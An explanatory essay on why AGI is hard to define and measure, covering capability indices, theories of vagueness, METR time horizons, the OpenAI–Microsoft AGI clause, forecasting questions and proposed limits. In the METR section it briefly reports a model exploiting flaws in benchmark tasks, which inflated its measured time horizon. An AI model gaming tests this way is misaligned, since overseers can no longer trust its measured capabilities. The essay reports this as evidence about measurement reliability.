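Fitting the weights would be difficult. If each situation is a year, there are only a few to learn from, and in nearly all of them compute, model counts and scores rose together. Many sets of weights would therefore fit the past equally well but give different results as soon as one component slowed down. Comparing companies within a year would provide more data, but the index would then measure companies. An index is worth building only if the outcome is slow or expensive to measure, because otherwise the AGI threshold could be set on the outcome itself.

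### How published AI indices measure up

No index discussed here combines all three components, but some meet part of this standard. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, reports sensitivity well. It calculates the rankings in 47 alternative ways, including other rescaling methods and several voting rules, and uses the results to give each country a range of ranks. A range would also suit an AGI threshold, because a system that passed under all 47 methods would have a much stronger claim to be AGI than one that passed under 24.

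Artificial Analysis bases the weights in its professional indices on frequency of use, so AutomationBench-AA makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index but 5% of the law index. But rare tasks can still be important. A lawyer may rarely need to spot a fatal clause in a contract, but could lose the client by missing one. Fitting the weights to an outcome, such as clients' ratings of finished work, would show whether frequency is a good guide to importance.

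The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes closest to the standard. Its values are fitted to benchmark scores, so nobody has to decide how much weight to give each benchmark. Ho and colleagues tested the underlying scale against time horizons, the length of task that models can complete. They used about 60% of the models to estimate the relationship between the two, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. The predictions explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

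This is evidence that combining benchmarks helps, but the test was small. Six individual benchmarks did better than the combined scale, but each had results for at most 13 models, about half as many as the scale had. Ho and colleagues also chose the test models at random, so the result does not show that the scale can predict the time horizons of future models.

A time horizon is also a test result, not an outcome such as wages or output. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that the two measures may agree because they share the same flaws. If developers train models for the kinds of task that appear in both, both will rise even if the models improve much less at everything else.

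Ho and colleagues left compute out of their calculation, which made the scale more useful because they could then ask how much capability a given amount of compute produces and how that changes as methods improve. If compute had been part of the scale, part of the answer would have followed from how the scale was built.

Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis, and reported the two that failed. However, the predictions for each work-related benchmark drew on the other three, and Zhu notes that leaving out all four at once would have been a harder test. The study also bears on whether an index should include compute, which added little among these recent models once Zhu had allowed for their release dates.

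## Where can a line be drawn if capability grows by degrees?

Even a well-justified index of general ability would need a cut-off. Suppose everyone accepted an index scored from 0 to 100 and agreed that AGI begins at 80. A system that scored 79.9 would fall short, although no user could tell it apart from one that scored 80. Lowering the cut-off to 79.9 would create the same problem at 79.8.

This is a version of the heap paradox, which ancient writers credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if we remove grains one at a time, we eventually have to call a single grain a heap. The argument for AGI runs like this:

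1. A system that scores 100 is AGI.
2. If a system with a given score is AGI, so is a system that scores 0.1 less.
3. Therefore, after 1,000 steps, a system that scores 0 is AGI.

The conclusion is absurd and the first premise is hard to deny, so the second must be at fault, even though each step looks harmless. Philosophers call words that give rise to this kind of argument vague. Such words have clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases that more facts about the object don't seem to settle.

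### What theories of vagueness imply for an AGI date

According to epistemicism, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, one of the steps is false. A sharp line exists, but nobody can know where it is. The way people use a word fixes its boundary, and a slight change in usage would move the boundary without anyone noticing.

Under supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, a claim containing a vague word is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise neither. The second premise is then false, because some step crosses each acceptable line, even though no single step crosses them all.

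Degree theories hold that a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose "this is AGI" rises evenly from completely false at 70 to completely true at 90. That takes 200 steps of 0.1, so each step changes its degree of truth by only 0.005. The second premise is almost true each time we use it, but over 200 steps the small losses of truth add up to 1.

Suppose acceptable cut-offs run from 70 to 90, and the best system scores 68 at the end of 2027, 80 at the end of 2028 and 92 at the end of 2029.

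| Best score | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Degrees of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 (end of 2027) | Not AGI | Not AGI | 0 |
| 80 (end of 2028) | Either AGI or not, but nobody can know | Neither true nor false that it is AGI | 0.5 |
| 92 (end of 2029) | AGI | AGI | 1 |

A forecast of AGI by the end of 2028 would be right or wrong under epistemicism, but no judge could find out which. Under supervaluationism it would be neither right nor wrong, and under a degree theory it would be half right, so a bet on it might fairly pay half. Supervaluationism also has the odd result that "AGI arrived in 2028 or 2029" is true, because every acceptable line falls in those two years, even though neither "AGI arrived in 2028" nor "AGI arrived in 2029" is true.

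All three theories have well-known difficulties. One requires ordinary usage to fix a line to the nearest tenth of a point, which many philosophers find incredible. The other two need to say where the borderline range begins, which is hard because "acceptable cut-off" is itself vague. If 70 is an acceptable cut-off, for example, it is hard to explain why 69.9 is not.

People who need a date for AGI don't have to settle this philosophical dispute, because no side expects further testing to reveal whether the line is at 80 or 79.9. No side concludes that a vague word is useless, either. Basketball coaches, for example, use "tall" successfully even though it has no sharp boundary.

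### Vagueness and disagreement about criteria

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared reaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The destination is clear from far away, but once people get close, they can disagree about whether they have arrived.

A goal can be real without having a precise border. A family driving from Chicago to the Bay Area can head west without knowing exactly where the Bay Area begins, but near the end of the journey the passengers might disagree about whether they have arrived. The usual definition covers nine counties, which include the town of Gilroy but exclude Santa Cruz, although Santa Cruz is closer to San Francisco. Similarly, researchers could talk about AGI for twenty years without much need for a threshold, and they argue about one now because AGI seems closer.

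The passengers may also argue because they want to go to different cities. If one wants to go to San Francisco and another to Los Angeles, both will be happy to drive west for the first thousand miles. A more detailed map won't settle their later dispute, because they disagree about which city to go to, not about where either city begins.

Much of the disagreement about AGI is over what to measure rather than where to put the cut-off. Two people who both define AGI by the share of paid work a system can do may be unsure whether 55% is enough, but they could settle the matter by agreeing on a figure. Someone who defines AGI by efficient learning would reject any such figure, however precise. The two problems can also occur together, since people who accept the same list of abilities may weight them differently and then be unsure where to put the cut-off.

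In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts, such as art and democracy, "essentially contested", meaning that competent users will always dispute how to apply them. Calling a country a democracy is partly praise, so people who value different things (elections, equality, participation) have a reason to defend different criteria.

Aguilera Briones applies this idea to AGI. The word "intelligence" expresses approval, covers many abilities, and changes in meaning as new cases appear. Each side in the dispute also knows that others use the word differently. When researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early language model in 2023, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

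Aguilera Briones accepts that the fit with Gallie's theory is only partial. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example from which their versions of the concept descend, and the preprint leaves open whether AGI has one. Human beings are an obvious candidate. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that people have general intelligence, though they disagree about which feature of people matters, such as the work they can do or how quickly they learn. But Goertzel considers the human level arbitrary, so even this example has less authority in AI than ancient Athens has in arguments about democracy.

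Aguilera Briones needs only Gallie's modest prediction that more evidence about capability won't be enough to end the dispute. Recent history supports it, as people still disagree about whether AI is AGI even though it has become far more capable since 2023. A court or a company can still adopt a definition for its own purposes, much as election observers adopt criteria for a fair vote, but somebody has to have the authority to choose it.

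### Does anything happen at the line?

Where a line is drawn would matter less if crossing it changed nothing, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which was a clear milestone because everyone could see the explosion and because it affected the war immediately. They expect AGI to arrive without such a visible sign or immediate effects.

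Their main argument is that technologies take time to spread. Electricity and computers took decades to change the economy because firms had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise. AI would face the same obstacles even after it met an agreed threshold.

They also separate capability (what a system can do) from power (what people allow it to do). Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether anyone lets it run large experiments on patients. OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, therefore describes the state of the world as much as the system. They think we could only tell in retrospect that a particular system had been transformative, so a company's announcement of AGI is "not an actionable event" for businesses or policymakers.

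This argument is persuasive about economic growth but less so about misuse. A criminal with a capable model doesn't have to wait for industries to reorganise. Access to the model would still matter, as Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction implies, but the delay could be much shorter than decades.

The most serious reply is that AI could automate AI research. Better AI would then speed up the work that produces better AI, and progress might accelerate abruptly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that on a simple extrapolation this process may be less than a year from completion. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

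A quantity that grows smoothly can have a natural threshold if its growth causes more growth. If each infected person passes a disease to 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with 100 people ends after about 1,000 infections. If each infects 1.1 others, the outbreak keeps growing until that rate falls. A line at 1 is therefore not arbitrary, even though the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 is small. AI research might have a similar point, beyond which each improvement leads to a larger one. Research that doubles in speed hasn't necessarily reached that point, since a constant boost from AI could have the same effect.

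Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such a feedback loop is possible, could have some sudden effects and deserves an early warning system, but they argue that definitions of AGI don't capture it. A system could automate AI research and still be unable to do most other jobs, or match people at most jobs without starting a feedback loop. If this is right, the feedback loop argument supports a threshold for automated research but gives no reason to place an AGI threshold at the same point.

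### How METR measures a time horizon

These problems affect METR's time horizon, which measures models in hours of human work. METR has calculated it for models going back to 2019.

For its 2026 results METR used 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a task while METR times them. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task.
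2. An AI model attempts every task several times, using software tools but without human help. Each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has this formula, which METR (2026) writes in an equivalent form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

- *t* is the length of the task in human working time.
- *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.
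- β (beta) is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon (*h*) of 12 hours and a slope (β) of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. With a slope of 1, it would be 3 hours.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length.

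### From 50% to 80%

The table gives both horizons for models from late 2025 and early 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
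| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

If AGI required a time horizon of an eight-hour working day, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would qualify at 50% success and no model would qualify at 80%. The choice of success rate can also change how the models rank. Opus 4.6 has almost twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50%, but a shorter one at 80%. The uncertainty at 80% is large enough that the true order could be different.

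The success rate to require depends on the use. A 50% rate may be enough for a programmer who can check the result in a minute and try again, but a hospital would want far more than 80%. On the fitted curve, Opus 4.6 would have a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

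Newer models have longer horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the ratios in the table would put the 80% horizon between 4 and 9 hours.

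### How firm is the figure?

The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 61 hours, so we can't be sure that the model passes the eight-hour test even at a 50% success rate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take "the specific number literally" (Cotra, 2026). One reason is that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours with these tasks are unreliable.

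The human times are uncertain too. METR lacked a valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

Reasonable choices in the analysis can change whether a model passes a threshold. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, which is less than a working day. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

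In another check, METR counted every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on short tasks the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Under a 10-hour threshold, Opus 4.6 would have gone from passing to failing even though its results had improved.

Cheating can have an even larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in some tasks, and Metavert reports that the model's estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

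### What the tasks leave out

METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can usually check the answer. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR also measures how long tasks take people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when a person judges the whole piece of work. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

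The November update added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's horizons, projected from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with figures that companies have published about their own work. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because METR's horizons were not measured directly, but finding shorter horizons inside companies is consistent with METR's own warnings about messy work.

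### How far does moving the line move the date?

When a quantity grows exponentially, even a large change in the cut-off may move the date it is reached by only a few months. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. If that rate continued, the time horizon would grow from 8 hours to 16 in about four months.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans have a similar effect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

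The table converts these differences into time, assuming that every horizon doubles in 129 days.

| Choice or error | Difference in horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| A cut-off of 16 hours instead of 8 | 2 times | 4 months later |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 times | 5 months earlier or later |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 4.3 to 10.3 times | 9 to 14 months later |
| OpenAI's internal work instead of benchmark tasks | 33 times | 21 months later |

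The last figure is probably too low, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than projected. Disagreement about which work counts could therefore change a forecast by years, compared with perhaps a few months for vagueness about the cut-off.

Equal ratios of task length don't always represent equal progress, however. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI, and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Cut-offs at 5 and 25 minutes would require nearly the same ability.

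### When arbitrary lines work

Legislators often draw sharp lines through gradual changes. Many countries let people vote at 18, although nobody gains political judgement overnight. Driving at 71 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 70, yet a limit of 70 is useful because drivers know how fast they may go and police know when to stop them. The lack of a natural boundary at either number is a poor objection to these laws. An AGI threshold could likewise be defended as a convention that people adopt because they need one.

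Age limits work partly because a birth certificate proves a person's age and nobody can reach 18 early. Speed is almost as easy to measure, and a driver who slows down to avoid a fine is doing what the law intends. A developer, by contrast, can inflate a model's score by training it on the test questions. Even with secret questions, a measurement with an interval from 5 to 61 hours would be much less certain than a date of birth.

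Mistakes near the line also have to be tolerable. A mature 17-year-old who can't vote this month will be able to vote soon. An AGI threshold may meet this condition when the consequences are small, since a developer whose system just misses it may have a better system within months. It doesn't meet the condition if the transfer of billions of dollars depends on one point.

Someone the parties accept must set the line in advance. Parliaments do this for voting ages, but no one has comparable authority over the meaning of AGI. Aguilera Briones proposes checking who wrote a definition, who gains from the result, who certifies that result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise the definition. A company that sells AI and defines AGI for itself would do badly on this check, as would a manufacturer that wrote its own safety standard.

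Another reason for age limits is that examining the judgement of millions of 18-year-olds individually would be slow, expensive and open to abuse. Only a few leading AI models appear each year, so experts can examine each one in detail, and a simple rule is less necessary for AGI. Predictability is still a good reason for a fixed line, especially in a contract.

The law draws different lines for different purposes. Americans can vote at 18, buy alcohol at 21 and become president at 35, and nobody has to decide which of these ages marks the real start of adulthood. Similarly, an eight-hour horizon at 80% success might be a sensible point for a software company to start giving a model a full day's work, even if it would be a poor test for a hospital or a safety regulator.

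## What happened when contracts, forecasts and policies needed an AGI threshold?

OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a condition of their partnership, so they needed to agree on a threshold before either knew when OpenAI might reach it. They appear to have dropped the condition in April 2026, five months before Greg Brockman suggested that GPT-6 Astra might mark the arrival of AGI.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

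When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would raise money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. For years, the companies' agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would have lost its rights just as the technology became most valuable.

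The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a number in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total it owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The companies had not published the agreement, so The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

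In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

The 2030 date limited how much Microsoft could lose in a dispute over those methods. If the panel had verified AGI at the start of 2028, Microsoft would have lost three years of access to them, compared with one year if the panel had done so at the start of 2030.

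A joint statement in February 2026 said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. It did not give the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the $100 billion test was still in force.

Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement without mentioning AGI. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and The Verge concluded the same.

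The companies had replaced a threshold with dates. This made their agreement somewhat less flexible, since Microsoft's licence will last through 2032 regardless of when or whether AGI arrives. But neither company has to persuade the other, or a panel, that AGI has arrived to settle when the licence ends.

### What the $100 billion test measured

The profit test had practical advantages. Accountants already measure profit, courts often settle disputes about it, and a developer can't increase it by training a model on test questions. The cut-off also made commercial sense, because Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay its early investors in full.

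The reported wording was less precise than the profit figure, however, because it referred to systems with the *ability* to generate the profits. OpenAI might therefore have claimed AGI before earning the money, and the companies could then have disagreed about a sales forecast. A test based on profits already earned would have been easier to settle.

Neither version would have measured how general a system is. A narrow system that designs medicines might earn $100 billion. A very general one might earn little if its competitors are just as good. Suppose OpenAI sells 50 billion tasks at $3 each and spends $1 on each, for a profit of $100 billion. If a rival releases an equally capable system and the price falls to $1.50, the same number of tasks earns only $25 billion, and OpenAI's system no longer meets the threshold even though its abilities haven't changed.

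This would matter to a regulator or forecaster who took the result as evidence of what AI can do, though it may not matter to companies that only want to divide money.

The expert panel could have considered generality directly, but it had no published measure or cut-off, so its decision might have depended on who the members were. An economist might have looked for effects on paid work, while a researcher who shares Chollet's view might have asked how quickly the system learns, so the two could have examined the same system carefully and voted differently.

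### The Metaculus questions

Forecasters need a threshold too. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has two well-known questions on the subject.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for a single system that can do all of the following:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation.
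- Score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the system has to work out what "it" refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
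- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets harder conditions:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine. Longterm Wiki has a copy of this condition.
- Control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.
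- Average at least 90% on the MMLU benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt.

The MMLU condition sets both an average and a minimum score, so a system can't make up for failing physics by excelling at law. But none of the four conditions requires long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider essential to AGI. The robot condition excludes systems that would meet a purely cognitive definition.

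A developer's "confident credible statement" that its system meets the criteria can settle either Metaculus question, even without a public demonstration. If people dispute the result of the weakly general question, its author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote, according to a copy of the question credited to Our World in Data (2023). The prediction market Manifold describes a similar committee for the general question. A bad ruling on Metaculus would mainly affect forecasters' scores, but few companies would accept a contract that let the other side certify its own success or choose most of the judges.

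### How the forecasts moved

The table gives the median forecast for each question at different times. It combines figures from Metaculus with earlier ones from The Decoder, Sarma and colleagues, and an archived copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 2070 |
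| 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both forecast dates are now decades earlier than in 2020, but neither has moved steadily. The general AI forecast went from 2030 to 2033 and back. Small movements may mean little. For example, during October 2025 the general AI forecast moved about four months earlier, while the weakly general AI forecast moved two months later.

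Both questions were still open in mid-2026, and forecasters disagreed widely about the dates. The middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

The weakly general question produced the more surprising forecasts. In 2023, forecasters expected a qualifying system within about three years. AI then improved enormously, but by mid-2026 they still expected to wait about another year.

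### When a precise criterion misses the point

One of the four conditions, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, may explain much of the delay. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI at work, said that models had reportedly met the other three, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT.

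Even the three successes don't quite satisfy the rules, because they came from three different models and the question requires one system. A newer model could probably do all three, but the SAT condition would still be hard to check, because companies rarely publish their training data and outsiders can't count how many SAT exams were in it.

The game condition is sensible because requiring a general system to learn quickly tests something like Chollet's idea of intelligence. Specialised programs had explored the whole game years earlier, but with far more than 100 hours of practice. However, a single old game is weak evidence about learning in general, and AI companies have little commercial reason to run this test. The question could stay open because nobody has tried, even if a current model could succeed.

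The criteria can also be too easy. A chatbot that passed all four weakly general tests might be unable to hold down any job, and some people who see a headline about the forecast will assume it means AI that can. Sarma and colleagues write that Metaculus sets a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI. They argue that forecasting sites have to narrow the target to make it verifiable, which also makes it easier to reach, so the forecast dates are probably too early. The *Montezuma's Revenge* test may be an exception, because a narrow condition can also delay a result that everyone would otherwise accept.

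The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on whether the market's author will be comfortable calling the system that settles Metaculus's general question AGI. It gave a 76% chance that the author won't be, but very few people took part, so the percentage is poor evidence of what forecasters think. The market is easy to settle only because it relies on one person's opinion, which is the problem that Metaculus's criteria were meant to avoid.

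Another way Metaculus has avoided defining AGI is to ask what companies will say. The question "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?" resolved "no". Anyone can check a company's statements, but the answer shows only how the company described its model.

The choice of threshold also affects forecasts about what happens after AGI. Metaculus has questions about employment, inequality and economic growth "five years after AGI". The answers could be very different if the five years began when a model finished an Atari game rather than when AI could do most paid work.

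### Two descriptions with medians 69 years apart

Survey researchers can avoid detailed tests by describing AGI in words and asking experts when they expect it. In the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the research group AI Impacts randomly assigned 2,778 AI researchers different descriptions of full machine capability.

Some survey respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median date for a 50% chance of this was 2047. Others forecast the "full automation of labour", when machines could work in every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2116.

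An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but its median forecast date was 69 years later.

The gap is more likely to come from the wording of the two descriptions than from slow adoption by businesses, because both groups were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. "Every task" may suggest a list of separate problems, while "every occupation" may remind people of nurses, plumbers and managers who deal with many problems at once.

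Even careful researchers can mix up such definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming humans at every task, and in another as carrying out most professions as well as a typical human. A machine could meet the second description long before the first.

Between surveys a year apart, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The survey is better evidence that researchers' expectations were changing than of when either event will happen.

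A newer survey, which Lee (2026) describes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, used a more detailed definition. AGI had to surpass top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and skilled forecasters in April and May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050.

| Survey | What machines must do | Maximum cost | Median |
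|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better than human workers | Less than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation, better than human workers | Less than human workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of non-physical work, better than top-10% experts | Five times the cost of a person | 2050 |

The 2026 definition leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the rest and permits a much higher cost. These differences make it easier to meet, yet its median forecast is slightly later than the first AI Impacts median. This may be because it compares AI with stronger human competitors, or because the two surveys asked different people. The AI Impacts comparison is more informative about the effect of wording because that survey randomly assigned the description each researcher saw.

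Some forecasters don't define AGI at all. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, ends its nine predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that this prediction doesn't define AGI. The same report graded ten earlier predictions and counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. It also promises to check every condition of a prediction instead of just the easiest one, which is a good rule, but the AGI prediction has no conditions to check.

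### What could lawmakers write into a statute?

Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

The EU's AI Act avoids the term "AGI" by regulating "general-purpose" models, which do not have to match people at any task.

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines "artificial superintelligence", a form of AI more advanced than AGI. Such a system would work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments and match or exceed people across most domains or tasks. It would also have the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

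Testing whether a system meets this definition would be difficult. The bill does not specify what "most" means, and neither does OpenAI's charter. It is also hard to prove that a system has no potential to escape control. But under the bill as introduced, a developer's duties would depend on training compute, not on whether a system meets the definition. Developers would have to submit systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, where officials would use the definition to decide what to look for.

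This division avoids some of the trouble that OpenAI and Microsoft had. A company can use its own records to dispute an estimate of its training compute, but if its duties began only when officials declared a system superintelligent, it could challenge almost every word of the definition.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed numerical limits on AI that is already more capable than people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and cross each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

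Altman and Brockman want companies to follow the same limits so that cautious ones don't fall behind. They suggest perplexity as the common measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a better model gives a higher probability to the token that actually follows. The calculation is:

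loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token, and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's measurements on private code that the company keeps out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports two points on the scale, and Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki on a third in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

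| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Models start solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects more transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The link with mathematics is some evidence that small changes in loss can matter a lot, but Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit in that range would be a precaution against unknown abilities, since nobody can yet tell from the loss what a model can do.

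Unlike training compute, perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity "a natural metric to track".

OpenAI takes this measurement after pre-training but before reinforcement learning, which is a serious weakness. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. Anthropic published a similar comparison in December. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

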